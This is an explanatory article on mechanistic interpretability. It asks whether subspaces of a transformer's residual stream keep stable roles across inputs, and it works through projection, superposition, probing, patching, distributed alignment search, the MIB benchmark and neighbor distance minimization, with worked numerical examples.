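# Do interpretable subspaces in a transformer's residual stream keep the same role across inputs?

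## What is a subspace of the residual stream, and what would a stable role be?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which its layers update one after another. The model predicts the next token from the final version of this vector. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many interpretability experiments use, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

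Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks run, is partly an attempt to find where in these vectors a model holds which information. One proposal is that the space of possible vectors divides into subspaces with separate roles. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, report subspaces of GPT-2 Small that hold the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Such a finding is useful only to the extent that the labels stay correct on new inputs. Someone who has examined a subspace on a few hundred sentences and labelled it "previous token" will want to rely on that label for other sentences, and it isn't obvious that this is safe.

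### How a transformer fills the residual stream

The residual stream starts with a learned vector for each input token, looked up in an embedding matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 adds another learned vector for the token's position. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) explains that Llama models instead rotate certain vectors inside the attention heads by an amount that depends on position.

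Each layer then consists of several attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add to the stream without overwriting it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two sums, which in words are:

h_mid = h_in + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

h_out = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

An attention head carries information from one token position to another. To update a position, it compares a "query" vector from that position with "key" vectors from the same position and every earlier one, giving each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The head multiplies the stream vector at each of these positions by a matrix that shrinks it to the head's working size, often 64 or 128 numbers, takes the weighted sum, and multiplies the result by another matrix that restores it to full length.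 In the usual shorthand, the matrices that produce the queries, keys and shrunken vectors "read" from the stream, and the last one "writes" to it.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, called neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. It then passes each neuron's value through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Layer normalization rescales the vector before each reading. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

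Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component subtracts it. A head that handles 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions can write to a part of the space that another head never reads, so the two need not interfere. This gives an architectural reason to expect subspaces with separate roles. *Talking Heads* provides some direct evidence, reporting that two language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. But the stream has a limited number of dimensions for components to share. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier MLPs together have a hundred times more neurons than the stream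 has dimensions, and so do the later ones.

### Projection, and why single coordinates are a poor guide

An activation is the vector that the model produces at one layer and one token position for one input. In a simplified residual stream with only three numbers per token, an activation could be h = (3, 1, 2). A subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. In three dimensions, the subspaces are the lines and planes through the origin, the origin alone, and the whole space. One example is the line of all multiples of (1, 1, 0).

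The projection of h onto this line is the point on the line nearest to h. To find it here, we replace each of the first two entries with their average and set the third to zero, which gives (2, 2, 0). The projection matrix P that does this has the rows (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Subtracting the projection from h leaves (1, −1, 2). Two vectors are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. The projection and the remainder are orthogonal because 2·1 + 2·(−1) + 0·2 = 0. The remainder lies in the plane of all vectors orthogonal to the line, and every activation splits in exactly one way into a piece on the line and a piece in the plane. For a subspace of any dimension, P = BBᵀ, where the columns of B are mutually orthogonal vectors of length one that span the subspace.

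Suppose the model stores the previous token on the line, with "John" at (2, 2, 0) and "Mary" at (−1, −1, 0), and keeps other information in the plane. The first coordinate of h is 3, of which 2 comes from "John" and 1 from the information in the plane, so that coordinate is a mixture of the two.

In real models, there is little reason for a feature to line up with a single coordinate rather than a mixture of them. Every component reads and writes through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model with the same behaviour but entirely different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call this having no "privileged basis". Trained models depart from this theory in that certain coordinates take extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to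 60 of these outliers among the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. When they applied a random rotation to every matrix of a trained model, its loss barely changed, and models they trained with random rotations built in did as well as ordinary ones. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

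The residual stream's raw coordinates are not wholly arbitrary, but the model does not depend on their being special, and grouping them is a poor way to separate information. When Huang and Hahn divided GPT-2 Small's stream into blocks of raw coordinates, the blocks isolated known pieces of information no better, on average, than blocks made after a random rotation.

### More features than dimensions

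A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model seems to need far more. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call it superposition when a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them almost orthogonal directions. The number of almost orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

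Representing more features than there are dimensions makes the features interfere with one another. One of their small networks had to represent five features in two dimensions, and when each feature was rarely active, it arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours and at −0.81 on each of the other two. A nonlinear step can filter out much of this interference if few features are active together. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the packing is possible only because of the nonlinearity, since a purely linear network of width m can represent at most m features orthogonally and discards the rest. Full-size models also appear to pack features this way. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found strong superposition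 in four families of open language models.

Huang and Hahn argue that subspaces can be orthogonal even when many feature directions overlap, provided the overlap is between features that rarely occur together. The previous token cannot be both "John" and "Mary", so the directions for those two can share a few dimensions with little interference. The previous token and the topic occur together all the time, so overlap between their directions would constantly cause interference. To test this, they trained a small network to represent 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one active per group. Directions overlapped within each group and were orthogonal between groups, and each group occupied five dimensions. The separation weakened when each group was inactive three quarters of the time, because features from different groups then seldom occurred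 together. The researchers built the groups into their data, so only experiments on real models can show whether natural language has groups this distinct.

A group of mutually exclusive features behaves like a variable in a computer program because it takes one value at a time. For example, "previous token" is a variable, and "John" is one of its values.

### Probes and patches

A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding out what an activation contains. A researcher collects activations from inputs where the answer is known, such as whether the previous token was "John" or "Mary", and fits a linear formula that predicts the answer from the activation's entries. In the three-dimensional example, the formula could add the first two entries and predict "John" if the sum is above 1 and "Mary" if it is below. It would predict "John" for h = (3, 1, 2), where the sum is 4, and "Mary" for h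 = (1, −3, 5), where the sum is −2. To examine a single subspace, the researcher gives the probe only the projection onto it. If the probe is accurate on inputs not used for fitting, the information can be extracted from what the probe was given.

A probe leaves the model alone. Subspace patching interferes with it. The researcher runs the model on one input and notes the prediction, runs it on another and stores the activation, and then repeats the first run with one change: at a chosen layer and position, the part of the activation that lies in the subspace comes from the other input. The model finishes its computation from there. With h as the original activation and h_other as the stored one, the patched activation is

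h' = h + P(h_other − h)

Let h = (3, 1, 2) and h_other = (1, −3, 5), whose components on the line represent "John" and "Mary" respectively. The difference h_other − h is (−2, −4, 3). Its projection onto the line is (−3, −3, 0), and adding that to h gives h' = (0, −2, 2). The component of h' on the line is (−1, −1, 0), which represents "Mary", and its component in the plane is still (1, −1, 2). Copying only the first coordinate from h_other would have produced (1, 1, 2), whose component on the line matches neither name and whose component in the plane has also changed.

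*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the formula for a single direction as h' = h + (p_other − p)v, where v is the unit vector along that direction and p and p_other are the signed lengths of the projections onto it. Huang and Hahn rotate the activation so that each subspace becomes a block of coordinates, swap one block, and rotate back. All three methods perform the same operation.

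How a researcher measures the patch's effect depends on the task. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural measure is how far the patch narrows or reverses the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

### Readable role and causal role

A subspace's readable role is the kind of information that a probe can decode from it. Its causal role is the aspect of the model's behaviour that changes when its contents change, which we can test by patching.

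Makelov and colleagues name two properties that a direction needs for patching it to change the output as intended. It must take different values on the two inputs, and later components must respond to it. A direction can easily have one property without the other. If every later component in the toy model read only the third coordinate, a probe would still tell "John" from "Mary" perfectly, but swapping their values would not change the output. Another direction might steer the output when changed, yet vary so little between the inputs that a probe can't use it to tell them apart. Even a successful patch doesn't guarantee that a direction has a causal role, because a badly chosen direction can misleadingly combine one that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but hardly varies.

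### What counts as a change of role

When the previous token changes from "John" to "Mary", the activation in the example moves along the line from (2, 2, 0) to (−1, −1, 0). This is a change of value, because the line still encodes the previous token. A subspace whose value never changed would carry no information. The role would change if, on computer code, the position along the same line tracked how deeply the current bracket is nested, and two inputs with the same previous token landed far apart on it. The label "previous token" would then be false for code, even if it described the line well on prose.

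The role is less clear for the first token of a text, which has no predecessor. A subspace for the previous token may hold nothing there, and it seems fair to treat "none" as another value of the same role. Whether a role counts as stable also depends on how its label is worded. "Something about the context" would fit nearly any input, while "the name John" would not fit an input where the name is Mary, so a test means little unless the researcher fixes the label beforehand.

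Evidence for a stable readable role would be a probe that keeps working across different kinds of input. For example, one could train a probe to read the previous token from the subspace on news prose, freeze it, and test it on code, dialogue and lists of names. If it fails on code, one could train a fresh probe on code, using only the same subspace. If the fresh probe succeeds, the subspace still holds the previous token and only the arrangement of values inside it has changed. If the fresh probe fails but one with access to the whole activation succeeds, the information has moved elsewhere and the role has changed. If the probe with full access also fails, the model does not hold the previous token on such inputs, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect. Huang and Hahn use no labels at this stage. They gather inputs whose activations point in nearly the same direction within the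 subspace, an approximation of what they call the preimage, and look for what those inputs have in common.

A subspace has a stable causal role only if the same swap has the corresponding effect across inputs. If the patch replaces "John" with "Mary", the model should continue as though the previous token had been "Mary", whatever the rest of the sentence is, and swaps in other subspaces should not have that effect. Huang and Hahn frame their quantitative question this way, asking whether a variable lies in the same subspace no matter what value it takes. A patch that does nothing on a particular input is weak evidence against stability, since many predictions don't depend on the previous token. A patch that changed the topic of the continuation on one input and a name on another would be much stronger evidence. So a subspace can keep its readable role on every input even if the model uses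 it on only some of them.

Stability here means keeping the same role across different inputs at one layer of one trained model. It does not imply stability across layers. Huang and Hahn learn a new partition for each layer they study, so the second subspace of layer 4 need not correspond to the second subspace of layer 6. It also does not imply stability across training runs. Two models can behave identically while their residual streams differ by a rotation, so the projection matrix that isolates the previous token in one model may pick out an arbitrary mixture of information in the other.

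## How is a subspace found when the researcher knows what to look for?

A researcher who wants to find where GPT-2 holds a token's position in the text already knows each token's position and can easily collect activations from any position. The researcher then has to find the directions along which the activations vary with position. Averaging is the simplest way to do this, and it needs no training.

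### Splitting an activation by averaging

Take a few thousand texts of equal length and record the activation at one layer for every position in every text. At position 7 the texts contain different words on different subjects, so averaging over them should blur those differences and leave what position 7 contributes. Averaging over all the positions in a single text should leave what belongs to that text as a whole. On this basis Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write each activation as a sum of four vectors:

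h(c, t) = mean + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here c stands for the text, or "context", and t for the position. The mean is the average of all the activations. To get pos(t), one averages the activations at position t over all the texts and subtracts the mean. To get ctx(c), one averages over all the positions in text c and again subtracts the mean. The last term, resid(c, t), is whatever the other three leave unexplained. (It has nothing to do with the "residual" in "residual stream".)

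For an example small enough to check by hand, let each activation be a single number, and take two texts with two positions each:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 3 |
| Text B | 5 | 7 |

The overall mean is 4. The averages at the two positions are 3 and 5, so pos is −1 at position 1 and +1 at position 2. The texts average 2 and 6, so ctx is −2 for text A and +2 for text B. Each entry is exactly the sum of the mean, its pos and its ctx, because moving from position 1 to position 2 adds 2 in both texts. For example, 7 is 4 + 1 + 2.

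Changing the 7 to a 5 makes the mean 3.5, the pos values −0.5 and +0.5, and the ctx values −1.5 and +1.5. The sums are then 1.5 and 2.5 for text A and 4.5 and 5.5 for text B, each 0.5 away from the true entry. Moving to position 2 still adds 2 in text A but now adds nothing in text B, so the step of 1 between the pos values is wrong for both.

Since pos(t) does not depend on the text, averaging produces exactly one vector per position even if position has a different effect in every text. The position vectors are therefore no evidence that position works the same way in every text. Such evidence has to come from the residuals, which are hard to interpret in a real model because every cell of the table also contains a particular token. If the token at position 7 is "river" in one text and "the" in another, the two activations will differ even if position has the same effect in both, and neither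 pos nor ctx can account for the difference. Song and Zhong found that the residuals were too large to neglect and contained token-specific information, but did not study them closely. A large residual could mean that position acts differently in different texts, or only that the texts contain different words. Telling these apart would require a further term for the token, or texts in which the same token appears at many positions.

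### What the averages look like in real models

Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to GPT-2, BERT (a model trained to fill in masked words), the multilingual model BLOOM and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They used 512-token passages from web pages, Wikipedia and GitHub code, with about 6,400 passages for most measurements. They left out the first token of each passage because it receives a disproportionate share of attention and distorts the results.

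The position vectors occupied only about 11 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, averaged over layers, and about 9 of Llama 2's 4,096. Plotted in order, they trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, on which neighbouring positions lie close together. On a scale from 0 to 1, their size relative to the activations as a whole (after subtracting the mean) was 0.84 in GPT-2 on web text, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2. BLOOM, like Llama, introduces position information only inside the attention heads, which probably explains much of the gap. In GPT-2 the figure stays close to 1 for most of the network and falls to 0.075 after the last layer, where the model may no longer need position information.

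When Song and Zhong took 32 passages from each of four documents, the text averages, or ctx vectors, formed four clusters, one per document. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. For GPT-2 on web text, it averaged 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. For Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, the contrast was much weaker, at 0.60 and 0.47. Song and Zhong reasonably describe these clusters as topics, but passages from one document also share an author, a format and a set of names, and we can't tell from the averages alone which of these the model represents.

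The position and context vectors also point in different directions, at least in the older models. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was about 0.05 in GPT-2 and BERT, below the roughly 0.1 that the researchers give for random vectors. In Llama 2, it was 0.19 on web text and 0.32 on Wikipedia text. The claim that the two sets are nearly orthogonal is therefore well supported for GPT-2, where Huang and Hahn also report separate subspaces for position and topic, but less well supported for Llama 2.

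Some evidence suggests that attention heads treat the parts separately. The weight a head gives to an earlier position depends on a score, which is the product of two activations with a fixed matrix between them. If we split each activation into its position part and everything else, the score splits into four terms. In GPT-2 and BLOOM, the term that pairs position with position dominated in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, while the term with no position part dominated in heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. This analysis breaks down a score the model already computes, and doesn't test how changing an activation affects the output.

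Song and Zhong also repeated the calculation on unfamiliar data, running GPT-2 and BERT on code and BLOOM on random tokens. The position vectors still filled only 10 to 12 dimensions and kept their smooth shape, even in random text, which has no topic or grammar. But they computed new averages for this data, and two curves can have the same shape while lying in different subspaces. A stricter test would project activations from code onto the subspace found on prose. The smoothness depends on training, since a small transformer that they trained only to add numbers had jagged, broken position vectors.

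### A count that bends through six dimensions

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, but they use a different notion of position and add interventions. They study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

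The researchers wrapped varied prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. Within this six-dimensional subspace, the averages form a continuous twisting curve, something like a helix.

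A curve through six dimensions lets the model tell 150 counts apart while keeping their vectors similar in length. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish, or the vectors for high counts would be enormous. Layer normalization makes the second option worse because it removes differences in length and leaves only differences in angle. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions. Certain attention heads also rotate the curve for the current count, which no matrix could do to a one-dimensional representation. The rotation lines up each count with a slightly larger line width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break just when the line is nearly full.

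To check that the model uses the subspace, Gurnee and colleagues deleted it from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also took a prompt whose current line had reached 42 characters, with a limit of 50, so that the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring layers, they subtracted the average vector for a count of 42 and added the average for some other count. This altered whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the change to the subspace's six dimensions.

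The deletion gives broader support for a stable causal role because it covers many texts. The substitution shows more precisely what the subspace does, but only on one prompt. The averages have the same limitation as Song and Zhong's, because they give one vector per count whatever the text. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that, in general, a subspace found this way may contain other features in superposition, though they think this is less likely here because the model is counting almost all the time, which leaves little room for other features.

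Averaging over a whole text can also fail when the variable is context, because a text may change subject halfway through and its average will then describe neither half. An alternative is to look for directions along which the activation changes slowly from token to token. One researcher tried this in a preliminary experiment posted online, using one layer of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the unusual persistence. Shuffling the tokens within each document destroyed it, so the effect depends on word order, not just vocabulary. In the examples the researcher inspected, these directions mostly seemed to follow the register, formatting and boilerplate of web pages. The experiment covers a single model, layer and collection of texts, and those descriptions rest on a small sample, so it is at most a hint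 about where a model represents context.

### What a probe's weights locate

Averaging works best when the researcher can sort activations into clean groups, such as all those at position 7. A probe can learn from messier data. The coefficients of its linear formula form a weight vector, and its output depends only on the activation's component along that vector. The model does not necessarily store the variable along this direction.

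A probe's weight vector can point in a different direction from the one in which the feature moves the activation. For example, let s be 1 when the previous token is "John" and −1 when it is "Mary", and let n be an unrelated quantity that varies between texts. Suppose the activation is (s + n, n). Changing the name moves the activation along (1, 0), but n also affects the first coordinate. The best probe for the name subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels n and leaves s. Its weight vector is therefore (1, −1), at 45 degrees to (1, 0).

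The difference matters when we use the weight vector to intervene. To turn "John" into "Mary" according to the probe, we would subtract (1, −1) from the activation for "John", which is (1 + n, n). The result is (n, n + 1), which is the activation for "Mary" with n increased by one. The probe now gives the desired answer, but the edit has also changed n, which is unrelated to the name.

A weight vector therefore gives a direction that is sufficient for reading the variable from the training data, but it does not show that this is the only such direction. If the model stores the name in two places, a probe may use either or a blend of both. The weight vector also does not show how many dimensions the variable occupies. Gurnee and colleagues found that a single linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it explained 98.5% of the variation, although the counts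 lie on a curve in six dimensions. A linear probe would be expected to score highly if the curve advances steadily in some direction while it twists in the others.

Using many probes can recover more of the structure. The same researchers trained one probe for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 82% of the variation among the probes' weight vectors, which agreed reasonably well with the averages. They also report that their earliest attempt, which relied on probes and patching, made little progress. They knew the task, but the quantities they had trained the probes to predict turned out not to be the ones the model represents cleanly.

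### Distributed alignment search

A probe is trained to read a variable, but its training doesn't depend on what the model does with that variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directly on the effects of swaps.

The researcher first writes down a causal model, a small program that might describe how the network solves a task, with named variables for its intermediate steps. For example, one task presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural program checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. The researcher wants to know whether some subspace of the network plays the same role as a variable in this program, such as "the first two match".

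Next, the researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions, k, and starts with a random rotation of the activation space. The first k coordinates after rotation are the candidate subspace. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the base's values in the candidate subspace with the source's. Unlike in ordinary patching, the subspace is still being learned.

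The program determines the correct output for each swap. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C), where the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the correct output is "false". Suppose the source is (D, E, F, F), where the first pair doesn't match. If we run the program on the base but set "the first two match" to its value in the source, the program treats both pairs as non-matching, so the correct output becomes "true". When the network's output after the swap differs from this, gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The network's weights stay frozen. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output.

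A tiny network in the paper shows why the rotation is needed. It computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It rotates the input pair by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds them, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. The hidden values are about −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). Suppose we want to change the first input of (0, 1) to 1 by swapping in a value from (1, 1), which should make the output "true". Copying the first hidden value gives 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54. This is less than 1.8, so the output stays "false". If we first undo the rotation, the coordinates are the inputs again. Copying the first one and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true". A researcher who swapped only individual hidden values would therefore conclude that the network doesn't implement the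 program, although it does so perfectly.

DAS also had a large advantage in trained networks. On the task with four objects, it reached 100% accuracy in the first layer of a network with 16 hidden units, while the best match from a search through groups of raw units reached 60%. Guessing would give about 50%. The researchers measured these accuracies on the same data they used to learn the rotation, so the results show that a suitable subspace exists for those inputs, but not whether it works for others.

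With enough freedom, the search can also find subspaces that mean little. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the score when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because among so many random directions some happen to push the output the right way. The risk is greater with alignment maps more flexible than a rotation.

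### A perfect score with the wrong label

Even when a subspace scores perfectly, researchers can be wrong about what it contains. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, using pairs that differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. If the sentences contain a negation, the direction of the implication reverses. The researchers hypothesised a variable for whether the first of the two differing words implies the second, and searched for it in layer 9. DAS found a subspace with 100% accuracy.

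They then searched inside that subspace with a second rotation and found that it broke down into a part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The subspace held the identities of the two words, "taxi" and "car", rather than the relation between them. The swaps had worked because copying both words from another input also copies whatever relation holds between them. Someone who stopped after the first search would have labelled the subspace "implication" and had perfect causal evidence for that label. On the task with four objects, the same check did not find the identity of the first object in the subspace for "the first two match". Accuracy stayed near 50%, so the network does seem to hold the relation itself on that task.

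Choosing the wrong number of dimensions can also mislead. A subspace with too few will miss part of the variable, and one with too many may include other variables. Plain DAS requires the researcher to try different sizes by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this with a mask, learned together with the rotation, that determines how many rotated coordinates belong to the variable.

### How the search performs on a common benchmark

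*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. In one of its two tracks, each method has to find features that match a given variable, which the benchmark then scores by swapping.

The benchmark's multiple-choice questions show how it distinguishes variables that usually go together, such as the position of the correct option and the answer token. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the correct one is last, so the answer is D. The source question labels its options E, Z, F and L, and the correct one is third, so the answer is F. If a subspace holds the position of the correct option, swapping in its value from the source question should make the model output C, the third label in the base question. If it holds the answer token, the model should output F. Because these outputs differ,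 a subspace that mixes the two variables can't pass both tests.

DAS is the only method in the comparison that learns its directions from the causal model. The others learn only which features to swap from a fixed list, which may contain the raw coordinates, principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. The simplest baseline swaps the entire activation. The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted output in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as reported by Mueller and colleagues. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

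| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token, simple questions about colours | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the answer, same questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the answer, school science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
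| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carried digit in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. The best-layer scores for the answer token mean little, because near the end of the network moving the whole activation can transplant the answer. The scores for the answer's position are more informative. On the colour questions, DAS reaches 91% against 68% for the whole activation, which suggests that the model holds the position in a subspace separate from the answer itself. Choosing among raw coordinates does better than one might expect, given how little the coordinates mean in theory, but still scores below DAS. The sparse autoencoder features do worse than the raw coordinates throughout this table.

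DAS is less successful on addition. The causal model is the method taught at school, where a 1 is carried to the tens column when the units add up to ten or more. For the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47, replacing the base's carried 1 with the source's 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS succeeded at such swaps about two thirds of the time in Llama's best layer, and Mueller and colleagues judge the results for Gemma 2 to be no better than chance. They offer two explanations. The models may not add in this way, so there is no such variable to find, or they may hold the carried digit in a form that no linear subspace captures. A later competition on the same benchmark gives some support to nonlinear methods in general. Entries that used nonlinear functions made substantial improvements in finding causal variables, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).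 It is hard to know how much of the improvement reflects how the models work and how much comes from the search being more flexible.

The benchmark also partly tests whether a subspace keeps its role on new inputs, because each task has separate training and test sets. For sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the two sets share no names, places or objects, so a subspace that worked only for "Mary" and "John" would fail on the test set. The task about cities also varies the context, using a random Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city as the source in half of the swaps. To succeed, a method must find a subspace that holds the city's continent both in ordinary prose and in a prompt that asks for it. DAS does this moderately well, with averages between 58% and 75% for Llama across the three attributes tested (continent, country and language).

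The benchmark is easier than an open-ended test of stability in two ways. First, it leaves out every example on which the model answers the base or the source incorrectly, so it does not cover inputs that confuse the model, where a role might be most likely to break down. Second, it lets a method choose the token position separately for each question. This is reasonable because the correct option can appear anywhere in the prompt, but it means a high score shows only that a subspace keeps its role at the positions the researcher chose, on one family of prompts. None of the tasks tests whether a subspace learned on one kind of text, such as quiz questions, holds the same variable in a different kind, such as code or conversation.

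## How can subspaces be found without naming their contents first?

Averaging, probing and DAS all start from a variable that the researcher can name, so they can't find one that nobody has thought of. Huang and Hahn developed neighbor distance minimization (NDM) to avoid this limitation. NDM learns a partition of the whole activation space into mutually orthogonal subspaces, using only activations collected on ordinary text. The researcher supplies no labels or causal model, and works out what each subspace contains only after NDM has learned the partition.

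### Why activations should bunch together

NDM assumes that each group of mutually exclusive features has its own subspace, orthogonal to those of other groups. Huang and Hahn suspect that mutual exclusiveness is more fundamental to superposition than the rarity of individual features, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues had emphasised. They reason that even rare features interfere if they usually occur together.

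If the hypothesis holds, each activation is a sum of at most one feature from each group. When we project many activations onto a single group's subspace, they fall along that group's few directions and have close neighbours, but if the subspace mixes two groups, they spread out over all the combinations of the two groups' features.

In a three-dimensional example, four activations encode two variables. The x and y coordinates together hold the first, which is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the z coordinate holds the second, which is either 1 or 2.

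| Activation | xy part | z part | xz part | y part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 2) | 1 |

Suppose we split the space into the xy plane and the z line. Every entry in the xy and z columns appears twice, so each activation has a neighbour at distance 0 in both subspaces. If we instead split the space into the xz plane and the y line, the nearest-neighbour distance along y is still 0, but the four entries in the xz column all differ, and each is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour. The correct split, xy and z, therefore has the smaller total distance, and we can compute these distances without knowing what either variable means.

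The gap persists in larger samples. If two variables have 100 values each, 1,000 activations will include about ten examples of each value but only about a tenth of the 10,000 possible combinations. A subspace that holds one variable will then contain many near-duplicates, while one that mixes both will contain hardly any.

### The objective

NDM learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any length or angle. Multiplying an activation h by R gives a rotated vector ĥ, whose coordinates are then divided into consecutive blocks, one for each subspace. Training solves

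minimise over R: (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾), subject to RᵀR = I

Here N is the number of activations, ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of the n-th activation, and n* is the index of the other activation nearest to it within that block. Distances are Euclidean. The search runs separately in each block, so an activation's nearest neighbour can share its current token in one block and come from a text on the same topic in another. The condition RᵀR = I keeps R orthogonal, which prevents it from bringing every distance close to zero by shrinking all the vectors.

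If the coordinates in the example were in the order x, z, y, with a block of two followed by a block of one, the objective would start at 1. Swapping z and y, which is an orthogonal transformation, lowers it to 0. In a real model, the required transformation is usually a rotation that mixes hundreds of coordinates.

Each training step on GPT-2 Small takes 128 activations and, within each block, searches up to 409,600 others for the nearest neighbour of each one. Gradient descent then adjusts R to bring the pairs slightly closer together, with the choice of neighbours held fixed. Rotating the space can change which activation is nearest, so the next step has to search again.

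### Why closer neighbours mean more independent subspaces

Huang and Hahn also justify the objective with information theory. Entropy, written H, measures how unpredictable a quantity is. The total correlation of a set of subspaces is the amount by which their separate entropies exceed the entropy of the whole activation:

C = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(X_S) − H(X)

C is zero when the subspaces are independent, and it grows as they share more information. If the four activations in the table are equally likely, the whole activation has an entropy of 2 bits. The xy plane and the z line have 1 bit each, so C = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The xz plane has 2 bits and the y line has 1, so C = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. This extra bit appears because y is always 1 − x, so the y line repeats information already in the xz plane.

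Rotating the space does not change H(X). For a continuous vector, H(RX) = H(X) + ln|det R|, where |det R| is the factor by which R multiplies volumes. A matrix that doubled every length would raise the entropy by spreading the activations over a larger volume. An orthogonal matrix preserves volumes, so |det R| = 1 and ln|det R| = 0. Since R cannot change H(X), the last term of C, it can lower C only by lowering the entropies of the separate subspaces. Neighbour distances can be used to do this because points lie closer together where a distribution is more concentrated, and a standard estimator of entropy uses the average logarithm of the distance to a near neighbour.

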